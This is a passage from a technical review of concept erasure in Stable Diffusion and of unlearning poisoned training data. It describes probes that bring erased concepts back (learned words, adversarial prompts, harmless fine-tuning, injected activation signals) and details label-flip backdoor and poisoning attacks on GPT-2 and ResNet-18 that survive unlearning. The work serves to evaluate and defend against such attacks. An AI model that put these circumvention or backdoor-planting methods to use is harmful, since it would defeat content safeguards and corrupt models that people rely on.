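Lu and colleagues describe two ways an erasure can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer steers generation towards the concept. In terms of classifier-free guidance, the erasure changes the difference that the prompt makes to the noise prediction, so the word "church" steers generation towards something else. In destruction-based removal, the prompt steers much as before, but pictures of the concept have become unlikely whatever the prompt. This kind of erasure changes the noise prediction made without a prompt, which reflects how likely the model is to produce each kind of picture.

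If the model can still draw churches but no longer does so when asked, an unusual input or a half-finished picture of a church should bring them back. A request for a church should produce a scattered mix of pictures, because the prompt no longer steers the model toward any particular subject. If the model can no longer draw churches, neither input should bring them back. The prompt should then fairly consistently produce some nearby thing that the model can still draw, and neighbouring concepts should be damaged more, because the edit has changed which pictures the model is likely to produce whatever the prompt.

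A method's derivation does not settle whether the method destroys a concept or only trains the model to avoid it. ESD starts from a formula that makes pictures of the concept less likely, which suggests destruction, but its loss trains only the prediction the model makes when the prompt names the concept, so the result could easily be avoidance.

### Seven methods, five probes

Lu and colleagues erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, using seven methods. Ten of the concepts were objects, including churches, golf balls and parachutes, and three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Five of the methods (UCE, RECE, ESD-x, ESD-u and STEREO) edit the model starting from the concept's name. The sixth is plain gradient ascent on 500 generated pictures of the concept, which the researchers stopped after at most 60 steps because longer training degrades the whole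 model. The seventh, Task Vector, trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often and then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction.

Each probe asks a different question about the edited model:

- **Learned word:** Does any text vector, even one that matches no real word, still lead to the concept?
- **Adversarial prompt:** Does any string of ordinary tokens lead to it?
- **Completion:** If the original model starts a picture of the concept, does the edited model finish it?
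- **Extra noise:** Does the concept appear when added randomness lets generation wander off its usual path?
- **Inpainting:** Can the edited model fill a hole in the middle of a picture of the concept?

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object, for every probe except inpainting. The unedited model scores about 78%. The last column covers concepts the edit should not have affected, so a high score is good there and bad everywhere else.

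| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned word | Adversarial prompt | Completion after 5 of 50 steps | Completion after 10 of 50 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
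| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods appear to erase the concept. When the prompt uses a learned word, UCE's score rises from 4.4% to 71.2%, nearly that of the unedited model, while gradient ascent's stays at 0.6%. ESD-x, which trains only the layers where text enters, is almost as easy to reverse as UCE. The concept returns about half as often with ESD-u, which trains the other layers.

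STEREO's training searches for text inputs that bring the concept back, and it holds up well against learned words, adversarial prompts and extra noise. But when the original model supplies the first ten steps, STEREO's model draws the object 21.2% of the time, compared with 3.2% for gradient ascent. Training against text inputs gives less protection here because the half-finished picture doesn't come in through the text. RECE resists adversarial prompts fairly well (7.2%), but not learned words or the completion of half-finished pictures.

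In the inpainting test, every method scored between 62% and 69% because the classifier saw the whole picture and the hole covered only about a fifth of it. The CLIP similarity between the filled-in area and the concept's name is a more useful measure. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. Task Vector's model still filled the gap with a recognisable *Starry Night*, despite its resistance to learned words. ESD-u did better here than gradient ascent, the opposite of what we would expect if ESD-u only avoids concepts and gradient ascent destroys them.

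The noise probe's scores are also somewhat inflated, because for each prompt Lu and colleagues made 24 pictures with different amounts of noise and kept the one that best matched the concept. If each picture had an independent 1% chance of showing the concept, at least one of the 24 would show it about 21% of the time, so some of ESD-u's rise from 1.0% to 27.7% may come from repeated tries. Standard samplers that add a moderate amount of noise gave 13% to 21% for UCE and the two ESD variants, which suggests that the low scores in the first column depend partly on using a sampler without noise. Lu and colleagues' proof sketch that noise can recover an erased concept assumes that the model has kept some trace of the concept, so it can't show that a trace exists.

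They also tracked what each model drew in place of the concept as the erasure got stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one substitute, while the ESD variants produced varied pictures, as the two accounts predict. This is weaker evidence than the recovery rates, because an avoidance method can also produce a consistent substitute. UCE, for example, can map every erased style to "art".

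The published version of the study adds a probe in which a small classifier, trained to detect the concept in half-finished pictures, steers generation towards that concept. This revealed traces of the concept even in models that had resisted other probes. From more than 100,000 generated pictures, Lu and colleagues concluded that most existing methods lead models to avoid a concept but do not remove it. That seems right for UCE, ESD-x and RECE. STEREO is harder to classify, and gradient ascent may do well partly because it damages the model more generally.

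### Wider benchmarks

Thirteen concepts is a small sample, and a classifier or CLIP can identify all of them. *EMMA* covers 206 concepts, including celebrities, logos and unsafe content, and tests five erasure methods with descriptions that never name the target. One description of a dog mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail. Objects erased with MACE were absent from 98.6% of pictures when the prompt named them, but from only 70.5% when the prompt was a long description. The figures were 89.7% and 61.7% for ESD, and 82.6% and 73.8% for UCE.

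The original model fails to draw the object from 23.2% of the long descriptions, so MACE's score of 70.5% includes failures that erasure didn't cause. Roughly two in five of the descriptions that worked on the original model still produced the object after MACE. The score is almost meaningless for celebrities, because the original model fails to draw the right person in 92.5% of cases.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) compares ordinary with adversarial prompts. The unedited model reproduced the concept about 95% of the time with either kind. After erasure with ESD, the rate was 26.5% for ordinary prompts and 66.7% for adversarial ones. With UCE, it was 18.5% and 36.9%. With Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, it was about 15% for both. But when generation started from noise that encoded a real picture of the target, with an empty prompt or just the word "image", the erased models reproduced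 nearly every class more than half the time. As with STEREO, a defence built for text inputs can fail against other kinds of input.

### What thorough erasure costs

In the experiment of Lu and colleagues, the methods that best resisted the learned word, gradient ascent and STEREO, also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Recognition of those concepts was only about 52% after either method, compared with 75.0% after UCE. When either method erased Van Gogh, even images of churches and images in Picasso's style were visibly worse.

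Seven methods, each tested at one setting, don't establish a fixed trade-off between preventing recovery of the erased concept and preserving other concepts. Moving from ESD-x to ESD-u cut recovery through a learned word from 65.9% to 31.8% and lowered the score on unrelated concepts by less than one point. The measured damage also depends on the metric. In Li and colleagues' tests of CeFlune, STEREO removed the target from 96.3% of pictures, while the average score for how well pictures matched their captions fell only from 25.75 to 24.74. An average over many captions can hide the loss of particular objects, but it does catch severe damage, as with SAeUron, which reached 100% removal in the same test while its caption score fell to 14.07.

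The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) gives a more direct reason to doubt that every method faces the same trade-off between removing a concept and sparing its neighbours. On unsafe content, Safe Latent Diffusion and ESD cut the share of pictures showing the target from 64.7% to 34.0% and 34.4%, respectively. But the score for sparing neighbouring concepts fell from 58.9% to 52.7% with Safe Latent Diffusion and to 12.7% with ESD. UCE kept 55.0%, mostly because it removed very little, leaving the target in 60.4% of pictures. However, anyone with the weights can switch Safe Latent Diffusion off.

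Neighbours usually suffer most, as Bui and colleagues found when they erased ImageNet classes one by one. *EMMA* finds the same thing across more concepts:

| | Erased object absent (%) | Random other objects kept (%) | Similar objects kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.7 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 16.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
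| MACE | 98.6 | 91.6 | 79.4 |

Concept Ablation did no damage here because it erased almost nothing. The other three methods harmed similar objects much more than random ones. After they erased bicycles, for example, the models had trouble generating motorbikes. The harm to similar artistic styles was even greater. The original model produced these styles 68.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% after MACE, 30.2% after UCE and 20.0% after ESD.

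The tests in most papers that propose an erasure method would miss this damage. *EMMA* lists nine such papers, and none tested similar concepts separately from random ones. Three of the ten earlier benchmarks it lists did test them separately.

*EMMA* also measures whether erasure changes the gender or ethnicity of the people a model draws when the prompt specifies neither. In the test on objects, ESD's gender score moved further towards men, from 0.005 to 0.014. The paper's discussion reports that ESD also increased ethnic bias, but its ethnicity scores stayed level or fell in the main results. The changes are small, and UCE, MACE and Concept Ablation did not consistently increase or reduce bias.

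Some of the disagreement about collateral damage is about what the erasure is meant to remove. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove Edvard Munch, whose work is related, and they don't think there is a settled answer. Losing Munch is a success if the request covers a whole family of styles, but damage if it covers only Van Gogh.

### Putting a small signal back

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, test whether a small internal signal is enough to restore the concept without changing the prompt or the weights. They use sparse autoencoders to find about 30 features that respond to the concept in the original model and respond less after erasure. They then add the original model's typical response on those features to the edited model's activations, using the same signal for every test prompt.

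The experiment covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough suitable pictures to test. A combination counted as recovered if the concept appeared at least 20 percentage points more often than with a random signal of matched size, and if the difference was significant in a paired statistical test. Forty of the 67 met both conditions. Objects and nudity came back in 26 of 28 combinations, but styles and copyrighted characters or logos came back in only 14 of 39.

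The total of 40 is optimistic because it counts the better result from two rules for choosing where to add the signal. Alone, the rules gave 37 and 22. Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they made some of their choices after seeing results on the test pictures. When they fixed everything in advance and generated new pictures for cats erased by UCE, the signal restored the cat in 7 of 48 pictures and the random signal in none. That misses their 20-point threshold and is far below the 76% for the same combination in the exploratory results. In a small test on FLUX, the two barely differed, with 11 of 48 for the signal and 8 of 48 for the random signal.

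A detector can also count a concept as recovered when it is not. Some "recovered" pictures had cat fur but no cat. Three people judged a sample of the cat pictures, and 10 of 20 made with the signal showed a recognisable cat in the scene the prompt described, compared with 1 of 20 made with a random signal, so the effect is real at least for cats. The 30 features did not bring back the brushwork of Van Gogh and Monet, but a simpler signal did, the average difference between activations with and without the concept. The failures with styles are therefore weak evidence that the styles were gone.

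### Could the probe be supplying the concept?

Most of these probes give the model information about the concept. A learned word is derived from pictures of the target, a half-finished image of a church already contains the church's outline, and Shi and colleagues take their internal signal from a model that can draw the concept. They acknowledge that the edited model might be building the concept from what they supply, and they found that their signal can produce the target even when the prompt doesn't mention it. A recovered church might therefore show that the model kept its knowledge of churches, or that it can follow instructions given in an unusual form.

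Evidence that an edited model can still reproduce a picture is easy to overrate. *TINA* (2026) searched for starting noise from which the model would redraw a given picture without a prompt, and called success "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge had survived. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports that a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, could also reproduce a recognisable version of the target. The group now rejects reconstructions whose intermediate stages look too unlike normal generation. This removes the random network's false successes, but a network that had learned to draw everything except the target would be a much harder case.

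*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) avoids part of the problem by measuring how probable the starting noise is. Almost any picture may have some noise that leads to it, but the noise for erased concepts was about as probable as the noise for ordinary pictures. The paper also tests the measure on a picture of a church cut into patches and shuffled. The model could redraw this picture too, but less accurately and from less probable noise. So the measure distinguishes natural pictures from strange ones, but this test does not show whether it also distinguishes concepts the model once learned from concepts it never learned.

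Tests that retrain the model on the erased concept are the most open to the objection that they teach the concept rather than reveal it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that after erasure with UCE and ESD, a little fine-tuning on the erased concept restored it in high quality, and took this as a sign that the deeper representations were intact. But *Opt-In Art* (2024) trained a generator on photographs, with no paintings, and then taught it an artist's style from a few examples. A model can evidently learn a style quickly without having known it before, so fast relearning is weak evidence that an erased concept survived.

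The control that would answer the objection is a model trained from scratch without the concept and otherwise identical, which is also the reference model for pattern removal. A researcher would run the same probe on both models with the same effort and compare:

evidence of retained knowledge = recovery from the edited model − recovery from the model that never learned the concept

If a learned word produced churches in 71% of the edited model's pictures and 5% of the other model's, the edited model must have kept much of the erased concept. If the other model's figure were 65%, the learned word itself would account for most of the churches.

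Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, ran a small version of this control. They trained two generators on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one with a digit left out. A learned word worked significantly worse for the missing digit. They found the same difference between concepts common in Stable Diffusion's training data and concepts probably absent from it. This is good evidence that a learned word can't make a generator produce every concept. But a generator of digits has few parts to recombine, while a large model that had never been trained on zebras might approximate one by combining horses and stripes.

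In Lu and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent looks like a partial control. The same word search that recovered 71.2% from UCE recovered only 0.6% from gradient ascent, so the search does not put a concept into every model. But gradient ascent also reduced the model's ability to draw unrelated things by about a third, and that damage may explain the low recovery. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, random signals recovered the target 2% of the time on average and signals from the wrong concept 4%, compared with 40% for the right signal, which rules out the explanation that any disturbance would work. Neither comparison shows whether the right signal would work on a model without the concept. That would be hard to test directly, because separately trained networks arrange their activations differently, and a signal copied from one may mean nothing in another.

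The objection matters less to someone who only wants to keep certain pictures from being made. If a user with the weights can produce those pictures, it makes little difference whether the knowledge came from the model or from the probe. But the objection matters a great deal for the claim that the model still contains an erased concept. The evidence for that claim is strongest when the probe adds the least information of its own.

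### Return after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures gives the model no examples of the erased concept, so if the concept comes back, the model must have kept most of what it needs to draw it. This is also the most ordinary way for an erasure to fail, because people fine-tune open models all the time.

*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning brought back some of what MACE had erased. In a test with ten erased celebrities, a detector recognised them 12% of the time after 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures, and 16% of the time after 1,000 steps on only 50 pictures. The rate rose with more pictures or more steps. In another case, a model that was fine-tuned after MACE had erased cars produced a car when asked for "a photo of an airplane".

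The effect varies a lot between methods. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned each edited model on four pictures of a dog, using three common techniques for teaching a generator a new subject. The figures are the percentage of tests in which a gun appeared.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
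|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| UCE | 8 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 | 30 | 32 | 28 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| ResAlign | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| SHACE | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

ESD's rate rose from 2% to 24% after DreamBooth fine-tuning, while UCE's rose from 8% to 10%. These figures are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so UCE's rise may be a single picture. UCE was also the easiest method to reverse with a learned word, so resistance to fine-tuning apparently doesn't guarantee resistance to attack. DreamBooth had a mixed effect on adversarial prompts against ESD. The success rate of one kind of attack rose from 20% to 51%, while that of another fell from 47% to 24%.

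Li and colleagues propose SHACE, in the last row, as a remedy. They found that some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, barely change during ordinary fine-tuning. They hypothesize that later training tends to pull these stable heads back towards their original behaviour, so SHACE leaves 30 of them alone and makes the erasure elsewhere. After DreamBooth, the same erasure went from 0% to 34% without this protection, compared with 6% when the heads were protected.

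Li and colleagues' own comparisons cast some doubt on the theory. Protecting 30 random heads and protecting the 30 least stable heads both gave 4% after fine-tuning. Leaving some heads alone clearly helps, but which ones doesn't seem to matter on ordinary tests. Protecting the stable heads worked better against one kind of adversarial prompt, at 16% compared with 42% and 38%, though most of that gap existed before fine-tuning. They also say that neither SHACE nor any other edit to the weights is generally guaranteed to withstand someone retraining the model on the concept itself.

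Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Not Forgotten* that links that poisoned training data planted in a model before erasure can survive several erasure methods, including some designed to resist recovery.

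## Unlearning poison when every poisoned example is known

Concept erasure usually starts from a concept's name, without a list of the training images that taught it to the model. Removing poison should be easier when every poisoned example is known. The forget set then contains all of the corrupted data, so retraining without it produces a clean model, and untraining and pattern removal have the same target. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested unlearning in this favourable case on an image classifier and a language model, and none of the methods they tried removed every kind of poison.

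### Eight methods and a tenth of the compute

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 for 10 epochs to label 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative. They typically poisoned 1.5% of the training data, which is 750 pictures or about 375 reviews, and gave each unlearning method the complete list of poisoned examples. A method could use at most 10% of the compute of the original training, which is ten epochs for the ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2. They consider even that generous, because a tenth of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money.

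Six of the eight methods are familiar from classifier research: fine-tuning on the retain set, gradient ascent, SCRUB, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), and EU-k and CF-k, which change only the last k layers (here, k = 3). The other two are variations. Noisy fine-tuning adds a little random noise to every update, and NegGrad+ combines descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set, weighted 0.999 to 0.001. Only the classifier was tested with all eight methods. The GPT-2 results omit SSD, and those for the backdoor also omit SCRUB.

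### Four kinds of poison

Indiscriminate poison makes the model worse at everything. The attacker first finds a set of bad weights, close to the normal ones but with low test accuracy, then alters the poisoned pictures until their gradient at those weights cancels the gradient from the clean pictures. If training reaches the bad weights, they stop changing. Pawelczyk and colleagues put no limit on how much a picture could change, which they admit may be unrealistic. Making the poison took about a week.

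Targeted poison makes the classifier mislabel one chosen test picture. The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled training pictures so that training on them produces a gradient in nearly the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label. The attack failed for about 70% of the target pictures, so those cases cannot be used to test unlearning.

The backdoor in GPT-2 used the word "Disney", which occurs in 355 of the training reviews and 58 of the test reviews. The attacker corrupts the labels of the training reviews that contain it. (The paper describes this in two ways, as flipping the label and as replacing it with the word "Disney".)

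Gaussian poison is random noise added to the pixels of a picture, or to the vectors that represent the words of a review. It does no noticeable harm, and its only use is to show whether unlearning has removed the trace of particular examples.

### A test based on known noise

The Gaussian test works because the tester keeps a copy of the noise. It has four steps:

1. Before training, add random noise ξ with standard deviation σ to each chosen example, and store ξ.
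2. Train the model on the noisy examples and the rest of the data, then run the unlearning method on the noisy ones.
3. For each chosen example, compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the *clean* input. It describes how the loss would change if the input changed slightly.
4. Compute the score −⟨g, ξ⟩ / (σ‖g‖), which measures how far g and ξ point in opposite directions.

If the model never trained on ξ, then g cannot depend on it, and the score follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the model did train on the noisy example, its loss there is a little lower than it would otherwise be, so moving from the clean input towards the noisy one tends to reduce the loss. The average score is then positive. (Pawelczyk and colleagues omit the minus sign, so the averages in their plots are negative.)

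In one run on the classifier, the average score was 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 after noisy fine-tuning. Both correlations are tiny, since a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers and a gradient pointing exactly opposite to the noise would score about √3072, or 55. But 0.234 is still about six standard errors above zero, because the average of 750 independent standard normal scores has a standard error of 0.04.

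The main results use a stricter measure. The tester sets a threshold that only 1% of scores for fresh noise exceed, then measures the percentage of poisoned examples that score above it. This was 2.8% for the poisoned classifier and should be 1% after perfect unlearning, a difference of only 1.8 percentage points.

Nearly every method did well on the usual loss-based membership inference test. But Pawelczyk and colleagues found that, at a false alarm rate of 1%, the test did no better than chance even on the original model, before any unlearning, so a good result did not show that a method had unlearned anything. An example's loss depends mostly on how hard the example is, and training on that example changes the loss only slightly. The Gaussian test avoids this problem because the tester knows what to look for and how the score should behave if it is absent. It also needs only one training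 run, unlike tests based on shadow models.

The Gaussian test requires someone to add the noise before training, so it cannot be used to audit an existing model. It also measures a harmless trace, so a model could fail the test and still be good enough for an owner who only wants to undo the harm.

### Poison meant to lower accuracy

The removal of indiscriminate poison is the simplest to measure, because test accuracy should return to the retrained model's level. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten epochs of unlearning.

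| | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 81.67 | 77.20 | 69.62 |
| Retrained model | 89.24 | 89.24 | 89.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 87.71 | 87.57 | 86.69 |
| SCRUB | 85.48 | 85.45 | 84.15 |
| CF-k (fine-tune last layers) | 71.20 | 72.69 | 63.80 |
| EU-k (retrain last layers) | 49.90 | 50.65 | 43.26 |
| Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Plain fine-tuning, often the weakest method in classifier research, did best. With 750 poisoned pictures, it recovered 80% of the lost accuracy, and with 1,250 it recovered 87%. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the classifier to random guessing. The table's column heading also lists noisy fine-tuning at 10%, but the caption mentions only the other two methods.

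Changing only the last layers made the model worse than leaving it poisoned. One likely reason is that the earlier layers still carried the effects of the poison. EU-k was also not trained for long enough, since its accuracy was 29.31% after two epochs and was still rising at ten.

The paper's table doesn't support its claim that SCRUB "completely fails" against indiscriminate poison. SCRUB recovered half of the lost accuracy with 750 poisoned pictures and nearly three-quarters with 1,250, though it was clearly worse than fine-tuning.

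The paper also lists a different accuracy for the retrained model at each length of unlearning, from 87.04% at two epochs to 89.24% at ten. If these models had trained from scratch for only that many epochs, retraining would have beaten every unlearning method over the same number of epochs. They seem unlikely to have trained so briefly, since two epochs are normally far too few to reach 87% on CIFAR-10, but the paper should have explained why the figures differ.

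### Targeted poison and the backdoor

No method removed the targeted poison while keeping the classifier accurate. Fine-tuning, EU-k and CF-k mostly preserved test accuracy but had little or no effect on the poison. Gradient ascent reduced the attack's success but lowered accuracy by well over ten points. Fine-tuning did much worse here than against indiscriminate poison, and an owner who watched only test accuracy would not notice, because targeted poison leaves accuracy normal.

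On GPT-2, no method removed the "Disney" backdoor either. With EU-k, test accuracy was 0% and the poison's success rate was 100%, whatever the budget. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that replacing the last layers with random ones ruined the model's ability to generate text. A model that never produces a correct label has presumably not kept a precise backdoor, so any wrong answer on a "Disney" review probably counted as a success for the attacker. EU-k still failed, because it broke the model, but the poison may not have survived.

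SSD's failure on the classifier is surprising because earlier studies had found it useful against poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial. It may also arise because earlier tests used triggers that look alike in every poisoned picture, which a few weights could plausibly store, whereas Gaussian poison adds independent noise to each example.

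### A success on one model and a failure on the other

The Gaussian test is the only one that Pawelczyk and colleagues ran on both models, so it allows the most direct comparison. These are the results for the classifier with 1.5% of the data poisoned.

| Classifier | Test accuracy (%) | Poison detected (%), 1% expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 2.8 |
| Retrained | 89.9 | 1.0 |
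| Fine-tuning | 90.2 | 2.8 |
| CF-k | 90.2 | 2.7 |
| EU-k | 88.8 | 2.6 |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0 | 2.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1 | 1.8 |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 87.3 | 1.5 |

Fine-tuning repaired most of the damage from indiscriminate poison but left the Gaussian trace unchanged. Noisy fine-tuning removed about 70% of the excess detections and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. The paper counts gradient ascent as a success on this model too, but that is hard to accept when accuracy was 62.1%.

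For GPT-2, the threshold allows 10% false alarms instead of 1%.

| GPT-2 | Accuracy, 1.5% poisoned | Detected, 1.5% poisoned | Accuracy, 2.5% poisoned | Detected, 2.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 11.87 | – | 14.32 |
| Retrained | 87.9 | 10 | 88.5 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.5 | 11.93 | 88.8 | 14.36 |
| NegGrad+ | 88.4 | 11.73 | 88.9 | 14.56 |
| SCRUB | 88.2 | 11.67 | 81.8 | 13.00 |
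| Noisy fine-tuning | 88.3 | 12.13 | 81.4 | 11.00 |

Pawelczyk and colleagues write that noisy fine-tuning and SCRUB reduce the Gaussian poison in GPT-2. At 1.5% poison, however, neither method had a measurable effect. Detection before unlearning was 11.87%, less than two points above chance, and the random error is around 0.7 points (with about 375 reviews and five runs), so there was hardly any trace of the poison to remove. At 2.5%, both methods reduced detection, but each also lowered accuracy by about seven points.

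The method that worked best on the classifier either had no effect on GPT-2 or damaged it considerably. The two experiments differ in architecture, type of data, amount of training and number of unlearning epochs, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Still, the results show that a method's good score on CIFAR-10 is poor evidence that it will work on a language model.

### Two explanations for the failures

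Pawelczyk and colleagues propose that poison moves the weights further than clean data does, so an unlearning method runs out of compute before it can move them back. To test this, they froze a ResNet-18 trained on clean data and fitted a logistic regression to its features. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so the distance between the models trained with and without the poison is well defined. Removing 384 poisoned examples moved the weights much further than removing random clean ones.

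They also propose that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data does not. If so, no amount of further training on clean data can reverse the change. They tested this with linear regression on 10,000 artificial examples, plus 1,000 poisoned ones. The gradients from clean data were nearly perpendicular to the direction from the poisoned weights to the retrained ones. For comparison, they removed 3,200 clean examples, a number chosen to move the weights equally far.

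The design of this second experiment limits how far its result generalizes. Each artificial example has 1,000 inputs, but 950 of them have only a ten-thousandth of the variance of the other 50. With a squared loss, gradient descent corrects errors along those 950 directions about 10,000 times more slowly. If poison moves the weights along those directions, a short training budget would barely reverse the change, although enough training would eventually undo it. The two explanations would then be partly the same, namely that unlearning is too slow.

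Both experiments used linear or logistic regression, and the results on the real classifier match them only in part. The linear regression experiment used indiscriminate poison, the same kind that fine-tuning on clean data mostly repaired in ResNet-18. If clean gradients were perpendicular to the repair in that network, accuracy should not have risen from 81.67% to 87.71%. The idea that clean gradients leave some directions untouched fits the Gaussian results better, since fine-tuning changed nothing there. But nobody measured the directions in a deep network, and harmless noise would not obviously cause a large shift in the weights.

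### A model with two weights

A tiny model shows how the second explanation works. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. There is one clean example with input (1, 0) and one poisoned example with input (0, 1), and both have the target 1. The squared loss is

(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²

Training from (0, 0) leads to the weights (1, 1). Retraining from the same start without the poison leads to (1, 0), so unlearning should bring the second weight back to 0.

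Fine-tuning uses only the clean example, whose gradient is (2(w₁ − 1), 0). The second entry is always zero, so w₂ stays at 1. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would slowly pull w₂ towards 0. At the settings Pawelczyk and colleagues used for the classifier, and assuming batches of 128, ten epochs would shrink an unused weight by about 2%.

Gradient ascent does use the poisoned example, but its gradient 2(w₂ − 1) is zero at w₂ = 1, where the model fits the poison perfectly, so w₂ doesn't move at first. Suppose a little noise moves w₂ to 0.99. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from 1 by 1.2. After 25 steps w₂ is 0.05, close to the correct value of 0, but one step later it is −0.14, and after 40 steps it is −13.7. The poison's loss keeps rising as w₂ passes 0, so the engineer would have to know the answer in advance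 to stop there. If the noise had moved w₂ to 1.01 instead, ascent would have increased it further, and it would never have reached 0.

SCRUB has a similar difficulty because the student and teacher give identical outputs at the start, so the push away from the teacher begins at zero. Noisy fine-tuning changes w₂ randomly, which blurs the trace but doesn't steer w₂ toward 0. This may be why it did best on the Gaussian test but still lost accuracy.

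In a real network, clean and poisoned examples use most of the same weights, so training on clean examples has some effect on what the network learned from the poison. The toy model is an extreme case, but it shows that a complete list of poisoned examples isn't enough to determine where the weights should end up. That depends on the retain set and, in the toy model, also on the starting point, because any value of w₂ fits the clean example.

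### What a larger budget or model might change

Some methods were still improving when they reached the limit. Between two and ten epochs, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the classifier with 750 poisoned pictures from 83.67% to 87.71%. Between six and ten epochs, noisy fine-tuning lowered detection of the Gaussian poison from 2.0% to 1.5%, while EU-k stayed at about 2.6%. More compute would probably have helped both fine-tuning methods, though perhaps not enough to justify choosing them over retraining. It is also unclear whether more tuning would have changed the results. Pawelczyk and colleagues list a single setting for SCRUB, for instance.

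GPT-2, released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, and its poison was added during fine-tuning on one narrow task. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) instead added the Gaussian noise during pretraining, the first and largest round of training. They trained models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments in the same training run. The noise remained detectable at the end, most clearly in sequences from late in training. An ordinary loss-based membership test found no signal for text that the model had read only once. The noise therefore also leaves a trace in a larger model, and the Gaussian test keeps its advantage there, but this study involved no unlearning.

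Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, then ran unlearning on the 2.7-billion-parameter model, using 48 of its noisy sequences as the forget set. Their method, PINT, starts from the fact that a language model predicts each token from an internal representation of the text before it. To recite a memorised sequence, those representations must carry information about the tokens that follow. PINT therefore minimises

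λ · HSIC(representations, next tokens) + (change in the representations of the retain set)

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures statistical dependence, in this case between a model's representations and the next token. For m positions in the text, it is estimated as tr(KHLH)/m², where K contains the similarity between each pair of representations, L has a 1 wherever two positions have the same next token, and H subtracts averages. The value is high when similar representations tend to precede the same token. With a suitable similarity measure, the exact value is zero only if the representations contain no information about the next token.

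PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, compared with 63% for the best of six other methods. Utility is the original model's perplexity on clean text divided by the new model's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so 91% means perplexity rose by about 10%, and 63% means it rose by almost 60%. Each PINT run took about 20 minutes on four H100 chips, a tiny fraction of the compute used in pretraining, so a small compute budget is not always the obstacle to unlearning.

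This is the best result so far on the Gaussian test, with some qualifications. Detectability runs from 0 to 1, and with only 48 sequences its random error is about 0.08, so a small trace could go unnoticed. The researchers also used the same score to choose among roughly 70 saved models per method, which favours models that scored well by chance, although every method had that advantage. PINT's loss also goes further than retraining would, because it pushes the model towards being unable to predict the tokens in the 48 sequences, many of which a model that had never seen them could still predict from its general knowledge of language.

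More importantly, Shkabrii and colleagues tested PINT only on harmless noise, not on poison that lowers accuracy, targets an input or plants a trigger. Both follow-ups share an author with the 2025 study and neither repeats its harmful attacks, so they extend that study but do not independently replicate it.

Yoon and colleagues regard poison as an especially informative test because it shows whether the training data still influences the model's behaviour, not only whether the model avoids certain outputs. That argument applies to the accuracy and backdoor tests, but less well to the Gaussian test, which measures gradients rather than behaviour. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned and retrained models can also differ on slightly altered inputs when all the training data is clean. Removal can therefore be incomplete for clean data too, even if poison makes this easier to see.

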